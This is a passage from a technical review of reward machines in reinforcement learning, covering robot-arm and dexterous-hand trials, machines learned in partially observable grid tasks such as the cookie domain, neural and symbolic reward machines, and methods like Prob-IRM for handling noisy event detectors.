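Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy for 300 episodes and tested it on a physical hand mounted on a UR5e arm, where it succeeded in 83.3 per cent of 60 trials. This is better evidence than a demonstration with no count of successes, but each purpose had only about ten trials, so the difference between 60 and 80 per cent is two trials. The researchers also set limits on the physical hand's grip manually, which the simulated hand did not need. They stopped the fingers at 1 newton for fragile objects and at 1 to 3 newtons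 for sturdy ones.

### Arms that only have to reach

Other recent trials on robot arms use a reward machine or automaton that software builds from a formula, and their tasks are simpler for the arm. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), a UR5e arm has to visit three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. It doesn't have to move any objects. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials. The researchers then ran it on a physical arm but don't report how many times.

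Manganaris and colleagues' method learns from failed attempts by treating the point the robot reached as if it had been the goal, a technique called hindsight experience replay. This technique changes the target in a remembered step, whereas CRM changes the machine state. In the simulated navigation tasks used for most of their tests, removing hindsight replay cut the average success rate from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent. CRM with shaping stayed below 4 per cent in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and task.

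Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, used simulated arms and a simulated hand from standard manipulation benchmarks, but replaced the original tasks with ones that depend only on the horizontal position of the fingertip, gripper or hand. On a scale adjusted for each robot, this position must rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. In the harder version, the robot must also return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target.

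The deadline makes the task a test of memory. The reward machine keeps a timer for each open deadline, with room for 50 entries. The baselines observed the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, or used a recurrent network. All the agents trained with PPO for 400,000 steps. Without the deadline, the agents with a reward machine soon satisfied the formula almost every time in most environments, and the baselines did as well only on one simulated arm, Fetch. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the agents with a reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal success rates.

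The baselines had both a different reward and a different kind of memory, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. At each step, they received the formula's robustness score, which depends on the history. Bozkurt and colleagues did not test a baseline that had the machine's rewards without its memory, whereas DeFazio and colleagues had done so with the walking robot. The results from Bozkurt and colleagues support combining the machine's rewards with its memory, but they provide no evidence about handling objects.

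### Detectors outside the simulator

Camacho and colleagues suggest that on a physical robot, an engineer could write the detectors using a depth camera and simple force sensors, or train networks instead. Their classification test makes this more believable, since a network easily learned to recognise the machine state from an image. But the images came from a simulator with a fixed camera and plain coloured blocks, and the training labels came from the perfect detectors that the network would have to replace. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, avoid predefined propositions by learning the events from images of demonstrations.

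A wrong reading would have a less lasting effect here than in the coffee task, because the machine has no memory and its state is correct again as soon as the detectors are. But kitting needs 15 detectors to be right at once. If each were right 99 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 15 would be right 86 per cent of the time at any one step, but only about 40 per cent of the time through all six steps of an episode. Some wrong combinations of readings would match no state in the graph, such as one that puts a red block both on the table and in the gripper.

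Detectors also take work for every new task. The peg-insertion example in *Exploiting Hybrid Policy in Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Temporal Logic Manipulation* (2024) requires propositions for whether the robot has grasped the peg, reached the hole and inserted the peg. Detectors for coloured blocks would not help with any of these. *SARM2* (2026) describes the same problem with learned models that track the stages of a single task, which are accurate but need new annotations for each task. Its alternative is one stage estimator, trained to recognise 22 classes of basic action across many tasks.

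The physical trials by Li and colleagues show how detection can fail on a robot. The force-sensing glove measures force in only one direction, so it couldn't supply the net force, torque or friction check that the agent had used in simulation, and the researchers set all three inputs to zero. The glove's eight sensors also cover only part of the hand. When the robot pressed an object, it often made contact where there was no sensor, and the researchers blame this for the 60 per cent success rate in pressing. After they moved the sensors, pressing improved significantly, but the success rates for other tasks fell.

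## Partially observable tasks: machines learned from the agent's own experience

In most of the tests so far, the agent could observe what it needed to know about its surroundings and needed memory only to keep track of its task. In a partially observable task, the agent receives an observation o instead of the environment's true state s. The probability of receiving o in state s is ω(o | s), and different states can produce the same observation.

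*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small map called the cookie domain. A hallway connects an orange, a green and a blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. When it presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again.

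Suppose the agent presses the button, looks into the blue room and finds nothing. The cookie must be in the green room. But back in the hallway, the agent sees the same thing it saw before pressing the button, when there was no cookie anywhere. It should now go to the green room, but earlier it should have gone to the button. No policy that depends only on the current observation can choose correctly in both cases.

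### The machine state as memory

The reward in this task needs no memory, because eating a cookie is always worth 1. A reward machine with one state describes it correctly. Methods that look for the smallest automaton consistent with the reward, such as that of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, would therefore find a machine that is correct but useless as a memory. The agent needs a larger machine, which tracks the hidden part of the environment:

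| Machine state | Where the cookie is | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | there is none | pressing the button leads to u₁ |
| u₁ | in the green or the blue room | a cookie in the green room, or none in the blue room, leads to u₂; the reverse leads to u₃ |
| u₂ | in the green room | eating the cookie leads to u₀; pressing the button again leads to u₁ |
| u₃ | in the blue room | the same as for u₂ |

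The policy is π(a | o, u), so the agent can act differently in the hallway depending on the machine state.

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if the full history adds nothing to what the agent can predict from the current observation, machine state and action:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ).

With a perfect machine, the best policy of the form π(a | o, u) is optimal for the original task. The researchers prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, where a belief state assigns a probability to each true state based on everything observed so far. But the proof relies on choosing the propositions freely, so there may be no perfect machine for the detectors an engineer has supplied.

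A perfect machine can also be larger than necessary. Three states are enough to behave optimally in the cookie domain if the agent always checks the blue room first. But finding such a machine directly would mean working out the best policy for every candidate, which the researchers thought would take too much computation.

### Learning a machine by predicting events

The engineer supplies the propositions and their detectors. In the cookie domain there are seven: four for the agent's location, and one each for a cookie in view, a button press and a cookie eaten. The procedure, which Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues first proposed in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), has four steps in the extended version of 2021:

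1. The agent acts at random for 200,000 steps, and the detectors turn each episode into a sequence of sets of true propositions. Software then removes consecutive repeats, because the number of steps spent in the hallway carries no useful information here. This shortens a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000.
2. Software searches for a machine with at most ten states that best predicts which set of propositions comes next.
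3. The agent learns a policy from the observation and the machine state, using Double DQN or a version of QRM.
4. If an event occurs that the machine had ruled out, software adds the episode to the data and searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent adopts it and starts learning its policy from scratch.

To score a machine, the software runs it over the recorded sequences. For each machine state u and current set of propositions σ, it makes a list, N(u, σ), of every set of propositions that came next at least once. The machine's score is the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all recorded steps. Shorter lists give a lower score, and lower is better.

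When the agent leaves the hallway, five outcomes are possible under the one-state machine: the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. The loss is log 5, or about 1.6. In state u₂ of the four-state machine, only three outcomes are possible: the orange room, the green room with a cookie, or the blue room without one. The loss falls to log 3, or about 1.1. In u₁ it stays at log 5, since the cookie could still be in either room.

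The best search method was also one of the simplest. It starts from a random machine, tries every change to a single transition, and keeps the best. When no change helps, it restarts from another random machine. With a ten-minute limit, it found the best machine, or tied for it, on 85 of 120 test problems. The next best method, constraint programming, did so on 60 and was strong mainly on small data sets.

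The events alone determine the machine's graph, and the score does not depend on the reward. The environment's reward trains the policy, and its average over the recorded steps sets the machine's reward function.

The lists record only which events can happen, so the method ignores how often they happen. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example in which a hidden force usually pulls the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force off. Pressing the button makes moving up far more reliable but doesn't change which events are possible. A machine that records the button press therefore scores no better than one that doesn't, and the search may miss it.

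Hidden information also makes counterfactual replay less reliable. A step into the green room that reveals a cookie cannot happen in u₀ or u₃, so replaying it there would teach the agent something false. The paper's version of QRM skips a replay if the event is not on the list of possible events for that machine state. This rule fails in the hidden-force example, where the same events are possible in both states but their probabilities differ.

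### Three grids with a hallway

The researchers tested the method on three domains, all of them grids. The agent moves one cell in any of four directions, and each move has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Each domain has the same three rooms and hallway:

- In the cookie domain, the agent has 5,000 steps to eat as many cookies as it can.
- In the symbol domain, a sign in the orange room shows one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to go to the matching symbol, in the room that the arrow indicates if there is one. It gets a reward of 1 for the right symbol and −1 for a wrong one.
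- In the two-keys domain, the agent has to reach coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, the keys start in random places, and the agent can carry only one at a time.

Three of the baselines, A3C, ACER and PPO, used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a learned summary of the past from one step to the next. The fourth, Double DQN, took the last ten observations as input. All four also received the detectors' output, so access to the events alone cannot explain differences in performance between them and the reward machine agent.

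None of the baselines made much progress in any domain, although all did better than acting at random. With the improved 2021 search, the agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and came close to one in the symbol domain. In the two-keys domain, QRM learned much better policies than Double DQN. The plots favour the baselines, since they show each baseline's best result at every point in training but the median of 30 runs for the new method.

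Ten observations should be enough in principle, because the shortest path between any two rooms takes fewer than ten steps. But an agent that still moves mostly at random takes much longer, so by the time it finds the cookie, the button press has probably dropped out of its input. The machine keeps that information for as long as it is needed. The recurrent networks were not limited to a fixed number of observations, so their failure is stronger evidence that the machine made learning easier. But this evidence covers only algorithms from 2016 and 2017, not every way of giving an agent memory.

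The choice of detectors also helped. Detectors for "button pressed" and "cookie in view" cover almost exactly the facts worth remembering, and an engineer has to understand the task to choose them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that suitable detectors could be hard to find for other tasks, and they leave open how to handle detector errors.

### Learning to recognise events from the reward

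Later studies tried to avoid relying on event detectors supplied in advance. Umili, Argenziano and colleagues kept a known automaton and trained a network to recognise its events in images (*Visual Reward Machines*, 2023). Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco developed this approach further (*Neural Reward Machines*, 2024), and Dewidar and Umili learned the automaton as well (*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, 2025). Krug and Neider replaced the detectors with formulas over the environment's state variables (*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, 2026).

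| Method | Supplied by the engineer | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | propositions and detectors | graph and rewards |
| Visual and neural reward machines, known automaton | symbols, graph and rewards | detectors |
| Fully learnable neural reward machines | number of symbols and of machine states | detectors, graph and rewards |
| Symbolic reward machines, given formulas | formulas for the events | graph and rewards |
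| Symbolic reward machines, formula templates | form of the formulas and number per state | numbers in the formulas, graph and rewards |

In these later studies, the agent sees its own position or the whole map and lacks only a record of what it has already done, so the environments are not partially observable in the way the cookie domain is.

A neural reward machine works with probabilities instead of definite labels. For each observation, a network gives every symbol a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The machine can then be partly in several states at once:

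qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁Mᵢ).

Here pₜ[i] is the probability of symbol i, qₜ is the row vector of probabilities over the machine states, and Mᵢ is the transition matrix for symbol i.

In the coffee task, suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being "coffee" and 0.2 of being "empty". The machine is then in u₁ with probability 0.8 and in u₀ with probability 0.2. If the network gives the next image a probability of 0.9 of being "office", the machine has reached the end with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is also the predicted probability of the reward. If the agent receives the reward, training adjusts the network to raise that prediction. The network becomes more likely to assign the correct symbol to both images, although nobody has labelled either of them.

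In 2023, Umili and colleagues tested this on Visual Minecraft, a grid world that the agent sees as an image. The agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem in either order and then go to the door, without touching lava. The reward rises as the automaton gets closer to its final state, so the network learns from every stage, not only the end.

The network was first trained on 32 of 40 recorded episodes, each with 30 images and 30 rewards, and tested on the other eight. It could predict the rewards while confusing the pickaxe with the gem, because the two play the same part in the task. An ordinary image network with an LSTM got only 40 per cent of the sequences right, largely because it almost never predicted the two rarest rewards. These accuracies are rough, since each test episode counts for 12.5 percentage points.

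In a second test, the agent learned to recognise events and to act at the same time. After every 40 episodes, the network trained on the newly collected data, and the policy used the estimated machine state as an input. Over 1,000 episodes, with three random seeds per method, this agent earned more reward than one with an LSTM. It did better partly because it had the correct automaton, which the LSTM agent lacked.

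The confusion between the pickaxe and the gem is a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of symbols that still fits the rewards. In 2024, Umili and colleagues used a task in which the agent had to visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. There are six ways to assign the three names to the items, and all six predict the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell from rewards which one is correct, however much data it collects. The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds such shortcuts from the task specification alone, about a thousand times faster than the baseline techniques.

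Such a shortcut is harmless in the original task, because the machine advances correctly under either name. It would cause problems if an engineer reused the network for a task such as "get the gem first" or relied on the names to check what the agent had done.

### Learning the automaton as well

Dewidar and Umili turned the transitions and rewards into trainable numbers too. The model trains periodically on recorded episodes to predict the sequence of rewards. The policy receives the current observation and the probability of each machine state.

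A trained network of this kind could easily learn vague transitions, such as a 60 per cent chance of moving to one state and 40 per cent of moving to another. To prevent this, the model divides its scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. With scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. At a temperature of 0.1, the first probability is above 0.9999, and the model behaves almost like an ordinary automaton.

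The tests again used a map with several items. The agent received either its position (x, y) or a 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Some tasks required the agent to visit items in a set order or in any order, and others added items it must always avoid. The agent learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, using five random seeds for each task and method.

The new method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, and its lead was largest when there were items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili suggest this is because touching a forbidden item brings an immediate negative reward, which gives the model a clear signal to learn from. They plot training rewards but don't report success rates, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is.

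The researchers tried machines with 5 states (125 transition probabilities) and 30 states (4,500), and the rewards were almost the same. An engineer may therefore not need to know the right number of states. However, the researchers set the number of symbols to its true value, five, and acknowledge that an engineer would often not know it.

They also argue that the automata make the agent's behaviour easier to explain than a recurrent network does, but the comparison of rewards doesn't test that claim. When the automaton isn't given in advance, the symbols have no names, so a person would have to look at which images produce each symbol to understand the graph.

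### Transitions that test formulas

Each transition in Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines has a guard, which is a formula over the state variables. The machine takes the transition whose guard is true, so it needs neither labels nor a network to recognise events. For example, the guard for reaching an office could be 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6.

Like the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the learning algorithm collects counterexamples and searches for the smallest machine that fits them all. Here an episode is a counterexample if the environment's rewards differ from the machine's. The search uses an SMT solver, software that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The agent then restarts its learning with the new machine.

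The algorithm has two versions. In one, the engineer supplies the possible guards, and the solver decides where to use them. In the other, the engineer supplies only a template, a box with a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and the solver also has to find the bounds. Supplying complete guards is much the same as supplying detectors. The researchers' tests confirm this, since formulas and ordinary labels gave identical results with the same random seed when the agent had the correct machine.

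Most of the tests used a version of Office World 15 units wide and 11 high. One task was to visit two offices in order and return to the start, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The other was to visit three corners. Krug and Neider ran both on the usual grid and on a continuous version in which the agent can be anywhere on the map. A third task used Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. In their version, the car climbs the hill on the right, returns to the valley and almost stops, then climbs the hill on the left.

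Both versions of the algorithm learned optimal policies on the grid and good but not optimal ones in the continuous tasks. Q-learning without memory did poorly, as did a DQN with the last 100 states as input. The researchers did not compare their method with a recurrent network, the more usual way to give an agent memory.

They also compared the learned machines with the true one for the office task. With given formulas, the learned machines were equivalent to the true one both on the grid and in continuous space. With templates, the machine for the grid was also equivalent, but in continuous space the guard for the first office was wrong in strips at most about 0.002 units wide.

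That precision is partly due to each office having its own reward, which lets the agent find out where an office is as soon as it enters. If the only reward came at the end, the solver would have to work out from complete episodes which earlier places had mattered.

The box template also suits states with few variables, because each box needs two bounds per variable. A box would need four bounds for a position on a map, 70 for the 35 variables of the simulated A1 robot, and 24,576 for the 12,288 values in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. A range for each pixel's brightness would rarely correspond to an event such as reaching a door. The method requires exact rewards, since it would treat any random variation in the reward as a counterexample.

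### The same maps in another form

Mountain Car is the only test environment described here that isn't a map of rooms or items. The image tests show a grid from above, and two of the three continuous tasks are versions of Office World where the agent isn't restricted to whole cells. Even Mountain Car has only two state variables, position and velocity, and its events are defined by simple ranges of these variables.

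Drawing a grid as an image makes perception only a little harder. In the version of Dewidar and Umili's task where the agent observes its position, the items must stay in the same cells, because only the position indicates which item the agent has reached. If the image version uses the same layout, there is only one image for each cell, and the network needs to learn little more than a lookup table. Dewidar and Umili report similar rewards for positions and images and take this as a sign that their method handles different kinds of input, but it may equally mean that the images were easy. A robot's camera would show the same door from many angles and in different light, and none of these experiments tests that.

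The experiments show that an agent can learn a useful machine without a person demonstrating the task or judging its behaviour. The agent learns from the environment's reward and, in the method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, also from the sequence of events. But an engineer still wrote the code that gives the reward. To give 1 for the first office and 2 for the second, Krug and Neider's simulator has to detect when the robot enters each office and keep track of the order. The reward code therefore contains the event detector and the machine that the learning algorithm no longer needs. Before a physical robot could learn this way, someone would have to build a way to detect that the task was going well.

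## Tests with event detectors that make mistakes

A detector on a physical robot will sometimes report an event that did not happen, or miss one that did. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of such errors using a robot that has to dig up gold on a small grid and carry it to a depot. Its reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the robot digs up gold, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the depot. Reaching the depot ends the episode, with or without gold. In the 2024 version by Li and colleagues, four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold.

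As in the coffee task, the error lasts. If the robot digs up pyrite and its detector reports gold, its record of the machine state moves to u₁ and stays there, because no transition leads back to u₀. The robot then has no incentive to dig for real gold, and at the depot it records a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0.

Small error rates add up over many steps, and a single false alarm can put the reward machine in the wrong state. If a detector wrongly reports gold on 1 per cent of steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent after 10 steps, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 500.

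### Estimating a machine state that the agent cannot see

Li and colleagues treat the reward machine's state as a hidden variable. When it acts, the agent has access to the machine but not to the true labels. It uses a detector to estimate the machine state, and the policy takes that estimate as an input. The agent's own history already determines the detector's output, but a good estimate makes the best behaviour much easier to learn.

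They compare three kinds of estimate:

- **Thresholding** (the 2024 paper calls it Naive) counts an event as true if the detector gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and then runs the machine as usual.
- **Independent belief updating** keeps a probability for every machine state, much as a neural reward machine does, and treats the detector's errors at each step as independent.
- **Temporal dependency modelling** predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent network. The 2022 paper used the same idea under the name reward machine state modelling.

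The mining robot example shows how the methods differ. The detector gives one pyrite cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold and the other a 0.6 chance. The table shows each method's estimate of the probability that the robot has gold as it digs. The last column gives the correct probability based on the detector's figures, assuming the contents of the two cells are independent.

| What the robot has done | Thresholding | Independent updating | Correct inference |
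|---|---|---|---|
| One dig at the 0.3 cell | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two digs there | 0 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Seven digs there | 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Then one dig at the 0.6 cell | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

A cell either contains gold or it does not, so if the detector is wrong about the first dig there, it is wrong about every later one. Independent updating instead treats each dig as a fresh chance of finding gold. After k digs at the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold, it therefore gives a probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ that gold has been found.

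The trained agents exploited these mistakes. The agent with thresholding usually dug at the nearby 0.6 cell and went straight to the depot with pyrite. The agent with independent updating dug in the same place over and over. A third agent, which updated its belief only on the first dig in each cell, learned to dig in several cells before going to the depot. In 2022, Li and colleagues also varied the size of the detector's errors. Thresholding worked well while every error was small, but it failed as soon as one cell fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

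Counting each cell only once works on a grid, but in a continuous space the robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so someone would have to decide which states are similar enough to share an error. A recurrent network can learn this from data.

Independent updating also cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier belief, which matters when part of the environment is hidden. Suppose a fact is true with probability 0.5 and, if true, has already moved the machine to u₁. The correct belief in u₁ is then 0.5. If a later observation shows that the fact was false, the correct belief drops to 0, but independent updating keeps its estimate at 0.5 or more because no transition leads out of u₁. A robot would have this problem if a second look gave it a better view of an object. Li and colleagues prove that, of their three methods, only prediction from the whole history can always represent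 the correct belief in a partially observable environment.

### Traffic lights, kitchens and coloured pillars

The 2022 paper tested these methods on two other environments, and the 2024 paper added a third:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and brings it home. Its only camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the traffic light if it reverses through the junction. The penalty for running a red light comes only when the agent gets home.
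- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can check only from inside the kitchen. Opening the kitchen door and doing a chore each cost 0.05, and leaving with everything clean earns 1.
- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car in MuJoCo gets the name of one of 18 colours. It has to touch the pillar of that colour and then drive to a portal. The car senses colours as red, green and blue values, and has to learn which values go with which name.

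Traffic Light and Kitchen are still grids, but the agent sees only part of them, as images. In 2024, Li and colleagues used neural networks as the detectors in all three environments. They trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with the true labels, which came to 103,000 steps in Traffic Light and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They trained the policies with PPO. One comparison agent had the true labels, and another had no access to the reward machine but used Recurrent PPO, which adds a memory network to PPO.

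| Environment | Thresholding | Independent updating | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders about outside | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

The light is red less than half the time, so when the agent reverses through the junction, thresholding always records no offence. Independent updating still assigns some probability to an offence, and the agent learns to wait.

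Independent updating makes the same mistake in Kitchen as in the mining task. After t steps outside the kitchen, its estimate of the chance that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, that is 98 per cent for each chore and about 95 per cent for all three together, when the true chance for all three is 1 in 27, so the robot has no reason to go in. Thresholding succeeds here partly by luck, because it assumes that no chore is done, which is often false but makes the robot go in and check.

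The Colour Matching agents did well even when their estimates of the machine state were poor. On recorded episodes of random driving, only prediction from history was accurate. Li and colleagues think the other two methods worked in training because the detectors were uncertain mainly near the distance at which a pillar starts to count as touched, and an agent can avoid that zone by driving closer. Agents can learn to make up for a mediocre detector when their behaviour can reduce its uncertainty.

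The agent using prediction from history learned about as fast as the agent with true labels and reached about the same final performance, while Recurrent PPO made little progress anywhere. The comparison with Recurrent PPO is less informative than it looks, because the history model had been trained on thousands of steps labelled with the correct machine state, whereas Recurrent PPO had to learn from rare rewards what to remember. Recurrent PPO's training also carried errors back through only four steps at a time, which makes it hard to learn to remember something for longer. The history model had the same limit, but its training supplied the correct state at every step.

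The method's main drawback is that it needs those labels. A history model predicts the states of one particular machine, so a new task needs new labelled episodes, and Li and colleagues warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. Thresholding and independent updating can instead reuse a general detector. Li and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, a drawing of the Traffic Light grid and asking it for the colour of the agent's cell. Its answers led to machine-state estimates nearly as accurate as those from the purpose-trained detector. But the drawing was clean, and they only scored the estimates on recorded episodes and did not use them to train an agent.

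### Learning the machine from uncertain events

In these tests the agent already had the correct machine. Parac and colleagues set out to learn the machine as well, with a method they named Prob-IRM. They presented a first version at the KR conference in 2024, which stored its values in a table and so could not handle continuous states. The October 2026 version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* uses neural networks trained with PPO. (Stochastic reward machines address a different problem, since they handle noisy rewards and not noisy events.)

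The method begins by working out how far to trust each sensor. Suppose that two of the 108 cells in Office World have coffee, and that the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both where there is coffee and where there is none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee after the sensor reports it is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Coffee is so rare that even a good sensor's reports of it are wrong about a third of the time. When the agent uses this figure to update its belief over machine states, with the same independent updating as Li and colleagues, it becomes 65 per cent sure that it has coffee.

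Prob-IRM learns the graph by sampling ten definite episodes from each uncertain one. Suppose an episode ends in success, and the sensors give probabilities of 0.9 for coffee and then 0.9 for the office. About eight of the ten samples will be "coffee, office", and one or two will be missing an event. Prob-IRM merges identical samples into one example, whose weight grows with the number of copies.

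A program named ILASP then searches for the machine. It does inductive logic programming, which means that it looks for logical rules that explain a set of examples. ILASP minimises

length of the rules + total weight of the examples they fail to explain.

A sample that contains only "office" would require a machine that accepts reaching the office without coffee. ILASP can ignore this sample because it has little weight. Prob-IRM builds on a method by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues that assumes perfect detectors. That method has to explain every example, so it would fit its machine to the sensor's mistakes.

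Parac and colleagues give successes, failures and unfinished episodes equal total weight, because an agent early in training fails far more often than it succeeds. Without this correction, the first machine encoded only the rule to avoid decorations. They also add examples generated from the current machine, at a quarter of the usual weight. A trained agent keeps to one good route, so the next search might otherwise drop the parts of the machine that the agent no longer visits. In one of the harder tasks, the added examples made learning much faster.

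An episode that contradicts the machine may reflect only a sensor error, so Prob-IRM uses an average over episodes to decide when to search for a new machine. After each episode, it computes −log p, where p is the probability that the current machine assigned to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). It starts a search when the average of these values exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p below about 55 per cent. It adopts the new machine only if it scores better on the examples.

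The shaping reward also uses the belief. Each machine state u has a potential Φ(u), equal to the number of machine states minus the number of edges between u and success. The agent uses the average over its belief:

Φ̃ = Σ (probability of u) × Φ(u).

Suppose a reward machine for a coffee task has four states, and the potential is 2 before coffee, 3 with coffee and 4 at the end. If the agent gives a coffee report a 65 per cent chance of being correct, the average potential rises from 2 to 2.65. At γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 2.65 − 2 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.97 for a certain detection. The agent therefore gets a larger bonus the more likely it thinks the report is to be correct.

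### Simulated sensors in Office World and Water World

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three Office World tasks with randomly generated maps and on three Water World tasks. They set the sensors to a confidence of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. At 0.8, a reported event has an 80 per cent chance of being real.

The paper also describes this level as a 20 per cent error rate, but the sensor is wrong on far fewer than 20 per cent of steps. With two coffee cells in 108, a sensor reaches a confidence of 0.8 if it is right on 212 of 213 readings, or 99.5 per cent of the time. A skilled agent that takes 20 steps has about a 9 per cent chance of a false alarm, while an untrained one that wanders for the full 500 steps has about a 90 per cent chance.

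In the main tests, the sensor for the first event in the task was noisy and the others were perfect. When the agent could start with either coffee or mail, both of those sensors were noisy. The baselines were a handcrafted machine with the same noisy sensors, Recurrent PPO with the sensor output as an extra input, and the older method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. The paper reports its results as learning curves, which the table summarises.

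| Task | Prob-IRM | Recurrent PPO | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | solved at every noise level | never consistent | good only without noise |
| Coffee and mail to the office | solved at every noise level | failed | good only without noise |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | failed | good only without noise |
| Touch red, green, blue | solved at every noise level | much slower | good only without noise |
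| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | solved at every noise level | slower, but solved | good only without noise |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | solved at every noise level | no progress | failed even without noise |

Prob-IRM generally matched the handcrafted machine in the end, though it often took longer because it first had to learn its own. The last column gives the clearest evidence that Prob-IRM's treatment of noise matters. In five of the six tasks, the older method did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. It failed in the remaining task for a different reason, which is that Parac and colleagues collected many contradictory episodes before each search, and the search ran out of time.

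The recurrent PPO results are less informative about noise, because it failed all three Office World tasks even with perfect sensors. Its difficulty there was learning what to remember. It also had no shaping reward, since shaping needs a reward machine. But that does not explain the gap on the coffee task, where Prob-IRM reached a similar level without shaping, only more slowly.

### More noise and longer tasks

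When Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handcrafted machine. With several noisy sensors, the handcrafted machine moves a little probability into its final state at every step. The software stops an episode once the belief in an ending reaches 0.5, so many episodes ended too early. The machine that Prob-IRM learned built up this false belief more slowly. A machine that describes the task correctly is therefore not necessarily the best one to run on unreliable sensors.

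Thresholding was tested in the same setting, at a confidence of 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 accepted every report and worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every report, so ILASP had nothing to learn from. In this test, keeping a belief removed the need to choose a threshold, but accepting the sensor's reports at face value was good enough.

Longer tasks were a bigger problem. With sensors at 0.8, the agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Even if the sensors fire correctly at all five places, a sampled episode contains all five events only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent of the time, and false reports add errors to some of those episodes. ILASP also needed more time. In the four-place task, its share of the total running time rose from less than 1 per cent with perfect sensors to an average of 27 per cent at 0.8, and reached 75 per cent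 in the worst run.

In the most realistic test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes of the coffee task. Their average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed events, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. The classifiers' errors kept even the agent with the handcrafted machine, which described the task exactly, from performing well, and Prob-IRM did only slightly worse.

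A trained classifier gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, so it can be wrong about the same cell on every visit. The belief update doesn't account for this. In an example from Parac and colleagues, an agent gets a coffee report and then keeps walking into a wall, so it stays in the same cell. Its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. They report that this made little practical difference in their experiments. One reason may be that the simulated sensors have the same fixed error rates everywhere, so a false alarm rarely repeats and the agent has no equivalent of the pyrite cell to exploit.

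Parac and colleagues also describe two ways in which the learned machine can be wrong. If the only way into the office is past the coffee machine, every successful episode contains coffee, and the shortest machine that explains the data leaves coffee out. This would do no harm in that building, but the machine would be wrong in one with a second door. ILASP can also omit a valid alternative because the examples carry limited weight. In a task where the agent may visit either A or B, ignoring one of the two can incur a smaller penalty than adding an edge for it. In theory, the method could then switch forever between an A-only and a B-only machine, but they consider this unlikely in practice because each switch needs far more episodes than the last.

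### How close the errors are to those of real sensors

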